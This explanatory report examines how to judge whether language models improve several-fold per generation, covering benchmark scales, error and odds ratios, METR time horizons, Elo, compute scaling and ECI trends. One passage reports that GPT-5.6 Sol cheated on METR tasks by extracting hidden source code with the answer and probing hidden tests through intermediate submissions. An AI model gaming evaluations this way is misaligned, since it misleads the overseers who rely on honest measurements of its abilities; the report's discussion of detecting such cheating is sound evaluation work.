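# Could language models keep getting several times better with each generation, and when would that be a game changer?

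## What would it mean for a language model to be several times better?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that reads text and produces text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their developers release new versions every few months and spend more on computers every year, so investors, buyers and forecasters ask whether the models can keep getting several times better with each generation, and when gains of that size would be a game changer. A gain is a game changer if it changes who or what does a kind of work, or how fast the economy grows, rather than only improving an existing product. Answering either question requires a definition of "several times better", and people in the field use at least seven.

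### How developers make, run and test a model

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to determine which piece of text comes next. Training sets these parameters. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error in each prediction. Post-training then makes the model useful, for instance by rewarding answers that people like. A reasoning model has had extensive post-training by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and it works through a problem at length before answering. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

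Inference is the use of a finished model. Inference compute is the computing power used to produce an answer, including any reasoning before it. The developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time someone uses the model.

To compare models, researchers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, often just the percentage of right answers. A benchmark can distinguish between models only when it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score zero, although GPT-2 was much more capable. On an easy test, two strong models can both get nearly everything right.

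A generation is a new model that its developer presents as a step up from the last. The time and computing power between generations vary widely. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 followed eleven weeks later.

### Ranks, differences and ratios

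Coverage of the GPT-6.2 release shows how easily a multiple can be applied to the wrong quantity. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a cheaper model in the release, GPT-6.2 Sol, outscored GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about one-seventh of the cost. A Russian-language news report, InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), stated that Sol surpasses the older model sevenfold at everyday tasks. OpenAI claimed a sevenfold difference only in cost, and it is hard to think what it would mean for the answers to be seven times better.

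Statisticians classify scales by the arithmetic they permit, and some scales only rank things. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported a ranking from AA-3D, a contest in which people vote between 3D works that different models built from the same instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra was first at its release, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and then GPT-6.2 Sol. The order alone doesn't show whether the leader is far ahead or barely ahead.

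Other scales have meaningful differences but no natural zero. Temperature in degrees Celsius is a standard example, since zero degrees does not mean an absence of temperature, as JoVE, a publisher of teaching material, points out. A day at 20°C is ten degrees warmer than a day at 10°C but not twice as warm, which is clear in Fahrenheit, where the same two days are at 68 and 50.

The best-known single score for language models is of this kind. Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI, applies the same method with different units. In the original units, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The ratio of these scores, 1.66, is meaningless because the zero point is the difficulty of one benchmark that the researchers picked. If the zero were one unit higher,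 the scores would be 0.60 and 1.65, a ratio of 2.75, and the formula would fit the data equally well. The gap between the two models would still be 1.05, so it can be used to compare other models. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, is about half that gap above GPT-4.

Only a scale with a true zero supports the word "times". Prices have one, and so do durations and counts of errors.

### One improvement, many multiples

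Even when a measure has a true zero, how many times better a model looks depends on what is counted. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and its successor answers 95%, the successor gives about 1.06 times as many right answers but makes half as many errors.

A third option is the odds of success, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the odds grow from 9 (90/10) to 19 (95/5), a factor of 2.1. This measure combines the other two, because the factor by which the odds grow always equals the factor by which right answers grow times the factor by which errors fall.

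The three measures show the same spread for real releases. The table applies them to scores that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists for the model of that name and for a predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench Science tests whether a model can carry out scientific work through a computer's command line.

| Test | Score before and after | Right answers multiplied by | Errors divided by | Odds multiplied by |
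|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% to 95% | 1.06 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% to 96.0% | 1.01 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% to 97.6% | 1.18 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4% to 64.6% | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.3 |

The choice of measure even changes which subject shows the largest gain. It is command-line science when measured by right answers, but mathematics when measured by errors or odds. This generation could accurately be described as half a percent better or as about three times better. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages many tests, the score for the same pair of models rose from 60.9 to 61.2, or half a percent, while the rate on OpenAI's internal test for false statements fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, a factor of 2.9.

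Which measure to prefer depends partly on a model's starting score. The share of right answers can't exceed 100%, so the successor to a model that scores 90% can score at most 1.11 times as high, and a score above a third can't triple. Error rates can still fall several-fold when scores are near that ceiling. Epoch AI, comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, notes that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%, though both are gains of five points. The gain from 90% to 95% is also the larger one when measured by errors or odds, but it is the smaller one when measured by right answers, which increase by a factor of 1.06 rather than 1.10.

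How many times better a model appears also depends on which questions the test includes. If one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the next gets 95, the second makes half as many errors and gives 1.06 times as many right answers. Adding 100 questions so easy that both models get them all right changes the scores to 95% and 97.5%. The second model still makes half as many errors, but now gives only 1.03 times as many right answers. If the 100 added questions are impossible instead, the scores are 45% and 47.5%. The second model still gives 1.06 times as many right answers, but makes less than a twentieth fewer errors. Error ratios are also less reliable near a perfect score, because they depend on a handful of questions. If one model makes two mistakes on a 100-question test and the next makes one, errors have halved, but the difference may well be luck.

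### Long tasks

Much useful work consists of many steps in a row, and small differences per step compound. Suppose the older model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and the newer one 95%, and a task has 100 independent steps that must all succeed. The older model would finish the task about 1 time in 38,000 (0.9^100) and the newer one about 1 time in 170 (0.95^100), a success rate about 220 times as high.

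The figure is arithmetically correct, but it makes the new model sound more useful than it is. A model can improve by a huge multiple and still fail too often for anyone to give it the job. A system that fails 169 times out of 170 is no more useful to most buyers than one that almost always fails. To complete the task half the time, the new model would have to get 99.3% of steps right, which means cutting its remaining errors by another factor of seven.

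Assuming that steps fail independently is also a strong assumption. If instead every step of a given task succeeds or fails together, because the model either understands that sort of task or does not, the 100-step success rates are again 90% and 95%, and the multiple drops back to 1.06. Real work usually lies somewhere between these extremes. Models and people can also notice and repair mistakes, which weakens the compounding further.

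The time horizon avoids some of this. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. In the example with independent steps, the older model has a 50% chance of getting through 6.6 steps and the newer one 13.5. If every step takes an expert equally long, the time horizon has doubled. So halved errors, a doubled time horizon and a 220-fold increase in the success rate on one long task can all describe the same change.

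Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one is three times as long as another. In a fit by Ho and colleagues, each 0.1-unit increase in their capability score goes with a time horizon about 1.45 times as long, so equal differences in the score correspond to equal multiples of the time horizon. Doubling the time horizon from two minutes to four counts the same as doubling it from two weeks to four, but few employers would pay the same for both.

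### What people prefer

Many qualities of a text or an image can't be checked against a right answer, so the usual method is to show people two outputs and ask which is better. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, summarises the votes. Under the standard formula, a model that is d points ahead of another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. In AA-3D, InfoCity reported 1,318 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1,271 for Claude Fable 5.2, a 47-point lead that means Astra should win about 57% of the time. Astra's rating is also about 4% higher, but that percentage doesn't measure how much better it is, because adding a thousand points to every model's rating would change the percentage without changing any of the predictions.

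The improvement in the running example looks small on this scale. Suppose voters see both models' answers to each question, choose the right one when only one is right, and otherwise toss a coin. The model with 95% then wins 52.5% of the votes, which gives it a lead of about 17 points. The lead is small because both answers are usually right, so most votes are decided by a coin toss.

A deeper limit of preference votes is that they record which output a person liked better, but not by how much. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that people preferred GPT-4.5 to the older GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday uses and nearly 70% for knowledge work. A 60% preference rate corresponds to roughly 70 Elo points. Users could have voted this way whether they found the new answers transformative or only very slightly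 nicer.

### What goes in and what it costs

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods since a chosen date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, treats one method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same performance with half the compute. This kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress. With 2023 as the base, a model trained with ten times the operations of a 2023 model, using methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

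*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that over about ten years methods became some 22,000 times as efficient while compute grew ten million times. Together, that is a roughly two-hundred-billion-fold increase in effective compute, but nobody believes that language models became two hundred billion times as useful. In the running example, a developer can't tell from the scores alone how much effective compute the step from 90% to 95% took. That requires a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, training data or compute. A claim that the next model will be "ten times bigger" describes its inputs, and a scaling law is needed to estimate how much better it will perform.

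Buyers may care more about the price of a given level of quality. Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6.2 Sol at 57 points on a later version of its index, level with GPT-6 Astra, and Mynavi News gives the cost per task as $1.01 for Sol and $6.24 for Astra. The same quality, as far as that index can measure it, had become about six times cheaper. (Astra scored 61.2 on the earlier version of the index, which used a different scale.) This multiple is measured in dollars, so it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, but it covers only work that a model could already do. A sixfold price cut on a model that is correct 90% of the time doesn't help a buyer who needs 95%, unless running the cheaper model several times and comparing its answers closes the gap.

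How much a model's price has improved also depends on whether it is measured per token or per task. OpenAI charges by the token, a fragment of a word, and cut its rates by 20% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The cost per task on the index fell more, by 36% to $4.00, because the newer model also uses fewer tokens per task.

### Version numbers

OpenAI's early version numbers reflected training compute. The largest GPT-3 model took about 3 × 10^23 operations to pre-train, and tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts GPT-4 at 2 to 2.5 × 10^25, about 65 to 85 times as many. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a discussion among OpenAI staff who described the convention as a hundredfold increase for each whole number. By that convention, an increase of half a number meant ten times the compute, since two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one.

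OpenAI used that reasoning to name GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Chen counted gains in compute and efficiency together when explaining this to Kantrowitz, so the tenfold step was closer to effective compute than to raw operations. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that GPT-4.5 used only about three times the training compute of GPT-4 Turbo.

GPT-5 broke the convention in August 2025. It very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until late 2024, developers had typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New reasoning methods then made post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, scaled up post-training on a smaller model. The same analysis also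 raises the question of whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that writes practice material for it.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI went back to scaling up. Brockman described it as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, but in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* he would not discuss the model's internal details. Outsiders therefore cannot say firmly how many times more compute GPT-6 used than GPT-5, let alone how GPT-6.2 compares with GPT-6.

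### From generations to years

Generations come at uneven intervals, so rates of improvement per generation have to be converted to yearly rates before they can be compared or projected forward. A gain of m-fold over T months is m^(12/T)-fold a year. If each generation is three times better than the last, the yearly gain is 3^0.4, or about 1.55-fold, when generations are 30 months apart, and 3², or ninefold, when they are 6 months apart. Over five years, the slower schedule gives a ninefold gain and the faster one gives a 59,049-fold gain.

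Under the old naming convention, each new generation would need a hundred times as much compute as the last. Compute would have to grow tenfold each year to reach that in two years, or nearly fivefold each year to reach it in three. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI considers the faster rate unrealistic but thinks the slower one might be feasible.

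Converting gains per generation to gains per year can also remove an apparent slowdown. Epoch AI reports that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the second gain took less time, from March 2023 to August 2025, while the first took from mid-2020 to March 2023. Per year, the gains are about 3.8-fold for the second and 3.6-fold for the first.

Very short gaps mislead in the other direction, by exaggerating the yearly rate. The sixfold price drop between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol took eleven weeks, and compounding it over a year gives a factor of more than 5,000. That number is an artefact of comparing the cheaper model of one release with the most expensive model of the one before, and OpenAI cannot move its customers down a tier five times a year. A yearly rate is worth projecting only if it is based on comparable models from several releases,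 all measured on the same scale.

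## How fast have language models improved so far?

Measured by time horizon, language models have improved at least threefold a year since 2019, and probably about sevenfold a year since 2023. ECI scores can't be converted into a similar multiple, but the best scores have risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models appeared in September 2024 than before. Both measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and since early 2026 the strongest models have begun to exceed what the underlying tests can measure well.

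### How the ECI joins benchmarks into one score

To follow progress beyond the useful life of any one benchmark, Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score then follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A model far below the difficulty scores close to zero, or the guessing rate on a multiple-choice test, and a model far above it scores close to 100%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability between those extremes.

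Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2. On the easier one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which the formula converts into a 10-point gap. On the harder one, model B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, another 10-point gap. Model C is therefore 20 points above model A, although A and C never took the same test. In practice nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores together. The original study did this for around 200 models.

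Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as "an abstract number". It sets the scale by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so a gain of 10 points is half the distance between them. Two models with equal scores can still have quite different strengths, and a developer can raise a model's score by training it for the sorts of tests in the index.

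### The trend in ECI scores

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning training and another to the record-setting reasoning models, using scores up to the end of August 2026. The line for non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year, starting with GPT-4 (126 in March 2023) and ending with GPT-4.5 (138 in February 2025). The line for reasoning models rises by about 14 points a year, starting with o1-mini (137 in September 2024) and running to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (162 in June 2026).

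Reasoning models also started higher. When OpenAI released o1-mini, the line for reasoning models was nearly 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace.

Differences between ECI scores are meaningful, but their ratios are not. So we can say that the index has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models arrived, but not that Claude Fable 5 is 1.3 times as good as GPT-4.

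Converting ECI points into a multiple requires another scale. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, each doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability has come with a gain of about five ECI points. At that rate, 14 points a year corresponds to the horizon growing sevenfold a year, and 6 points a year to 2.3-fold. This rule of thumb is based on past models and could fail for stronger ones.

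No model released between mid-June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5. By 13 August the fitted line had reached 164.5, two points above the best actual score, but that score was still within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 161 to 170. A two-month pause is not unusual either, since more than three months passed between the records of December 2024 and March 2025. If extended, the line reaches about 169 in early December 2026, with an interval of 165 to 175. Epoch AI fitted the line before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were released, so it does not show whether those models kept to the trend.

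### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research group, introduced the time horizon in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR measures it with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. A computer can check whether each task has been done.

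METR describes the remaining steps in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For other tasks it relies on experts' estimates. Each AI model then receives a set of software tools and six attempts at every task, and reviewers look through the suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

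chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's estimates of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply that b is about 0.6, a very gentle slope. With that slope, the model would still complete about 40% of tasks that take a person ten hours, about twice its 50% horizon.

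A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, because the tasks come with little background. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

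### From seven months to four

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a gain of about 3.3 times per year. In January 2026, METR revised the task set, increasing it from 170 to 228 tasks, and measured 14 models again. The table shows the doubling times and implied yearly gains under both versions.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
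|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold a year) | 131 days (6.9-fold a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold a year) | 89 days (17-fold a year) |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, so the yearly gain in the first row is slightly above 3.3-fold. The revised figure in that row also uses the old measurements for models from before 2023.

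These estimates all support the claim of several-fold improvement. Even at the slow end of METR's 95% interval for the whole period, a doubling every 223 days, the horizon triples each year. Since 2023, the interval for the doubling time on the revised tasks is 107 to 161 days, which means the horizon grows about 5-fold to 11-fold a year. The 17-fold figure is weaker evidence because it comes from the fewest models and METR gives no interval for it.

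The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the choice of tasks. With the new set, the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. This increased the gain between the two models from about 26-fold to 61-fold, or from 3.8-fold to 5.5-fold a year. METR suspects that the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties. In March 2026, after publishing these doubling times, it also corrected a statistical error in its curve-fitting.

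Time horizons kept rising with later models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-5 at 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. A fourfold gain in six months is close to the fastest trend in the table, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### Did progress speed up?

The best evidence that progress accelerated comes from a test of how well different trends predict new models' results. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Three of the curves were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line with at most one bend. The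 other five steepen continuously, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. For the ECI, they fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of models released in the next six months. They then added one more model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. For the time horizon, they used logarithms, so a straight line represents a constant doubling time.

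On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began higher and improved two to three times as fast. This result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in different ways, such as counting only the main numbered releases of the three largest Western developers. But some of the curves that steepen over time predicted almost as well. The data therefore support an acceleration, but they don't show whether progress moved once to a faster steady pace or is still speeding up. Forecasts for 2028 differ enormously between those two cases.

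WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five code submissions and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. It also has only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

The three measures that did accelerate lean towards mathematics and programming. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. Writing a persuasive essay or managing a client is much harder to grade automatically, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on such work may not have sped up as much.

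The cause of the speed-up is also less certain than the timing suggests. Developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and long written reasoning within the same few months, so the trend lines don't show how much each contributed. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the ECI's pace increased by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI's first reasoning model, and that the pace of METR's horizon increased by 40% in October 2024. The April date may be too early because the fitted line could change slope but not jump. If scores jumped, the line would have to bend sooner to reach the same height.

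### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially withheld from the public. The model's results revived the question of whether progress was accelerating further. Anthropic tracks its models on an internal version of the ECI, which isn't comparable with the public one because it includes private benchmarks. Anthropic's earlier models had followed a line that rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend.

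The implied acceleration depends on which model marks the end of the old trend. If it is Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year in Anthropic's figures, a factor of 1.9. If it is Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the pace rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. But only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the 67.4 figure is weak evidence about the pace over the next year.

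Chance could account for part of the jump, since individual models scatter around any trend and release dates are somewhat arbitrary. METR's measurement is also consistent with no jump. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, two months of growth would lead to about 17 hours at the pace since 2023, or about 19 at the faster pace since 2024.

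Another possible explanation is an unusually large training run. Outside analysts suspected that Mythos Preview was bigger than the Opus models, though Anthropic credited the gain to human research and gave few details. A one-off increase in size would improve one model without changing the pace of the others. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, fits this explanation because Anthropic found it only 1 point above the old line. But it is weak evidence against a lasting acceleration, since Anthropic must have developed most of Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could help.

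Naam argues that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with competitors. On the public index, Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.1 points behind the best model from another developer in late November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead in June 2026. Anthropic's best public score rose by 12.5 points between those releases, of which 3.9 came from catching up with and passing its rivals. By this rough count, catching up explains about a third of Anthropic's gain, and the other two-thirds matched other developers' progress over the period.

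The main evidence for a real and lasting acceleration comes from models that the public cannot use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, and METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The public index shows no second change of pace up to August 2026, and Claude Fable 5 was only half a point above Epoch AI's line for the whole industry.

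### Tests that last for months

Individual benchmarks show the largest gains, but they are the least suitable measure of how many times better models have become. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Solving a game in fewer actions earns a higher score. People can solve all the games, but the leading language models scored under 1% when the foundation launched the test in March 2026.

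About two months later the record was still only 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from July. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, on the same setup, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

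The setup affects scores as much as the model does. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. When ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with software that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, its best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. That 37.2-point gain is far larger than the 7.6-point difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup.

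The score rose 47-fold, from 1.5% to 70.3%, while its distance from a perfect score shrank only 3.3-fold. Neither number measures how many times more capable the models became. The 47-fold figure is so large mostly because the starting score was close to zero, since the designers looked for games that people can play and models could not. ARC Prize also noticed that models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. When success depends on understanding the game, a modest improvement in the model can produce a very large increase in the score.

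The cost of the test has changed much less. The near-perfect run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that scores bunch together near the maximum. Lee shows this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and developers have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

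Models have reached high scores faster on newer tests. Scores on MMLU, an older test, took about three years to rise from 44% to 86%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, and Claude Fable 5, released about half a year later, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, which leaves hardly any room for a successor to show an improvement.

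In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but finds it not appreciably better than the older, cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. People whose requests Opus 5.5 already handles well won't notice that Fable 5.2 can do more.

### Where the time horizon runs out

METR included very long tasks in its task set to avoid saturation, but the models have caught up with those too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Many of the human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and estimated the rest.

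When a model solves most of the long tasks, the data don't set an upper limit on its horizon. The gentle slope of the success curve adds to the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, raising the success rate near the halfway point by five percentage points would lengthen the horizon by about 40%. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from around 14 hours to 8 or 20.

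Longer tasks would help, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs to do it.

The size of the gain also depends on the reliability required. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% reliability in November 2025, but its horizon at 80% was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Mythos Preview later reached an 80% horizon of about 4 hours on METR's chart. Between these two models, the horizon grew roughly ninefold at 80% reliability and at least 3.3-fold at 50%, although METR changed its task set between the two measurements. METR expects horizons at different reliability levels to grow at similar rates in the long run, so the choice of level matters more when judging a single release than when judging a trend over several years.

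Many buyers would want a success rate above 80%. If the curve for Opus 4.5 held at higher reliability, the model's 95% horizon would be about two minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Cheating kept METR from reliably measuring a later model. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its usual tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Leaving out the affected attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR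 does not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so they can't be used to tell how many times GPT-5.6 Sol improved on its predecessor. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors.

### Benchmark tasks and real ones

METR's tasks all have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, but real work often has neither. Naam compared the benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the models completed real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam corrected for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

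Part of this difference comes from how METR defines a task's length, which is the time it takes skilled people who are new to the project. Someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times faster. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, benchmark horizons would still be three to four times as long as those at work.

A horizon 33 times shorter than the benchmark's can still grow quickly. It would reach the benchmark's present level after about five doublings, which would take less than two years at the pace METR has measured since 2023. Naam's more serious objection is that the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. That record covers only four months at one company, but it is one of the few such measurements that come from actual work.

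## What does more computing power buy?

More computing power improves language models fairly predictably, but each further step takes several times as much compute as the last. In pre-training, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the prediction error that training can remove. In curves OpenAI published for a mathematics test, ten times the compute for reinforcement learning roughly doubled a model's odds of answering correctly, and ten times the compute for inference roughly quadrupled them. These gains can still add up to several-fold improvements on some measures, and they were cheap while reinforcement learning took only a small share of the budget.

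### The scaling law for pre-training

Pre-training lowers a number called the loss. At every point in a text, the model gives a probability to each token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

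Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss follows a power law, in which multiplying compute by a fixed factor always divides the loss by another fixed factor. Their exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20). They advised developers to spend most extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text.

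Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B set how large these extra losses are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

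Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. With these constants, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 2.8 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the size and 1.8 times the text. They disagreed partly because they used a training schedule of the same length for every model, which made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length.

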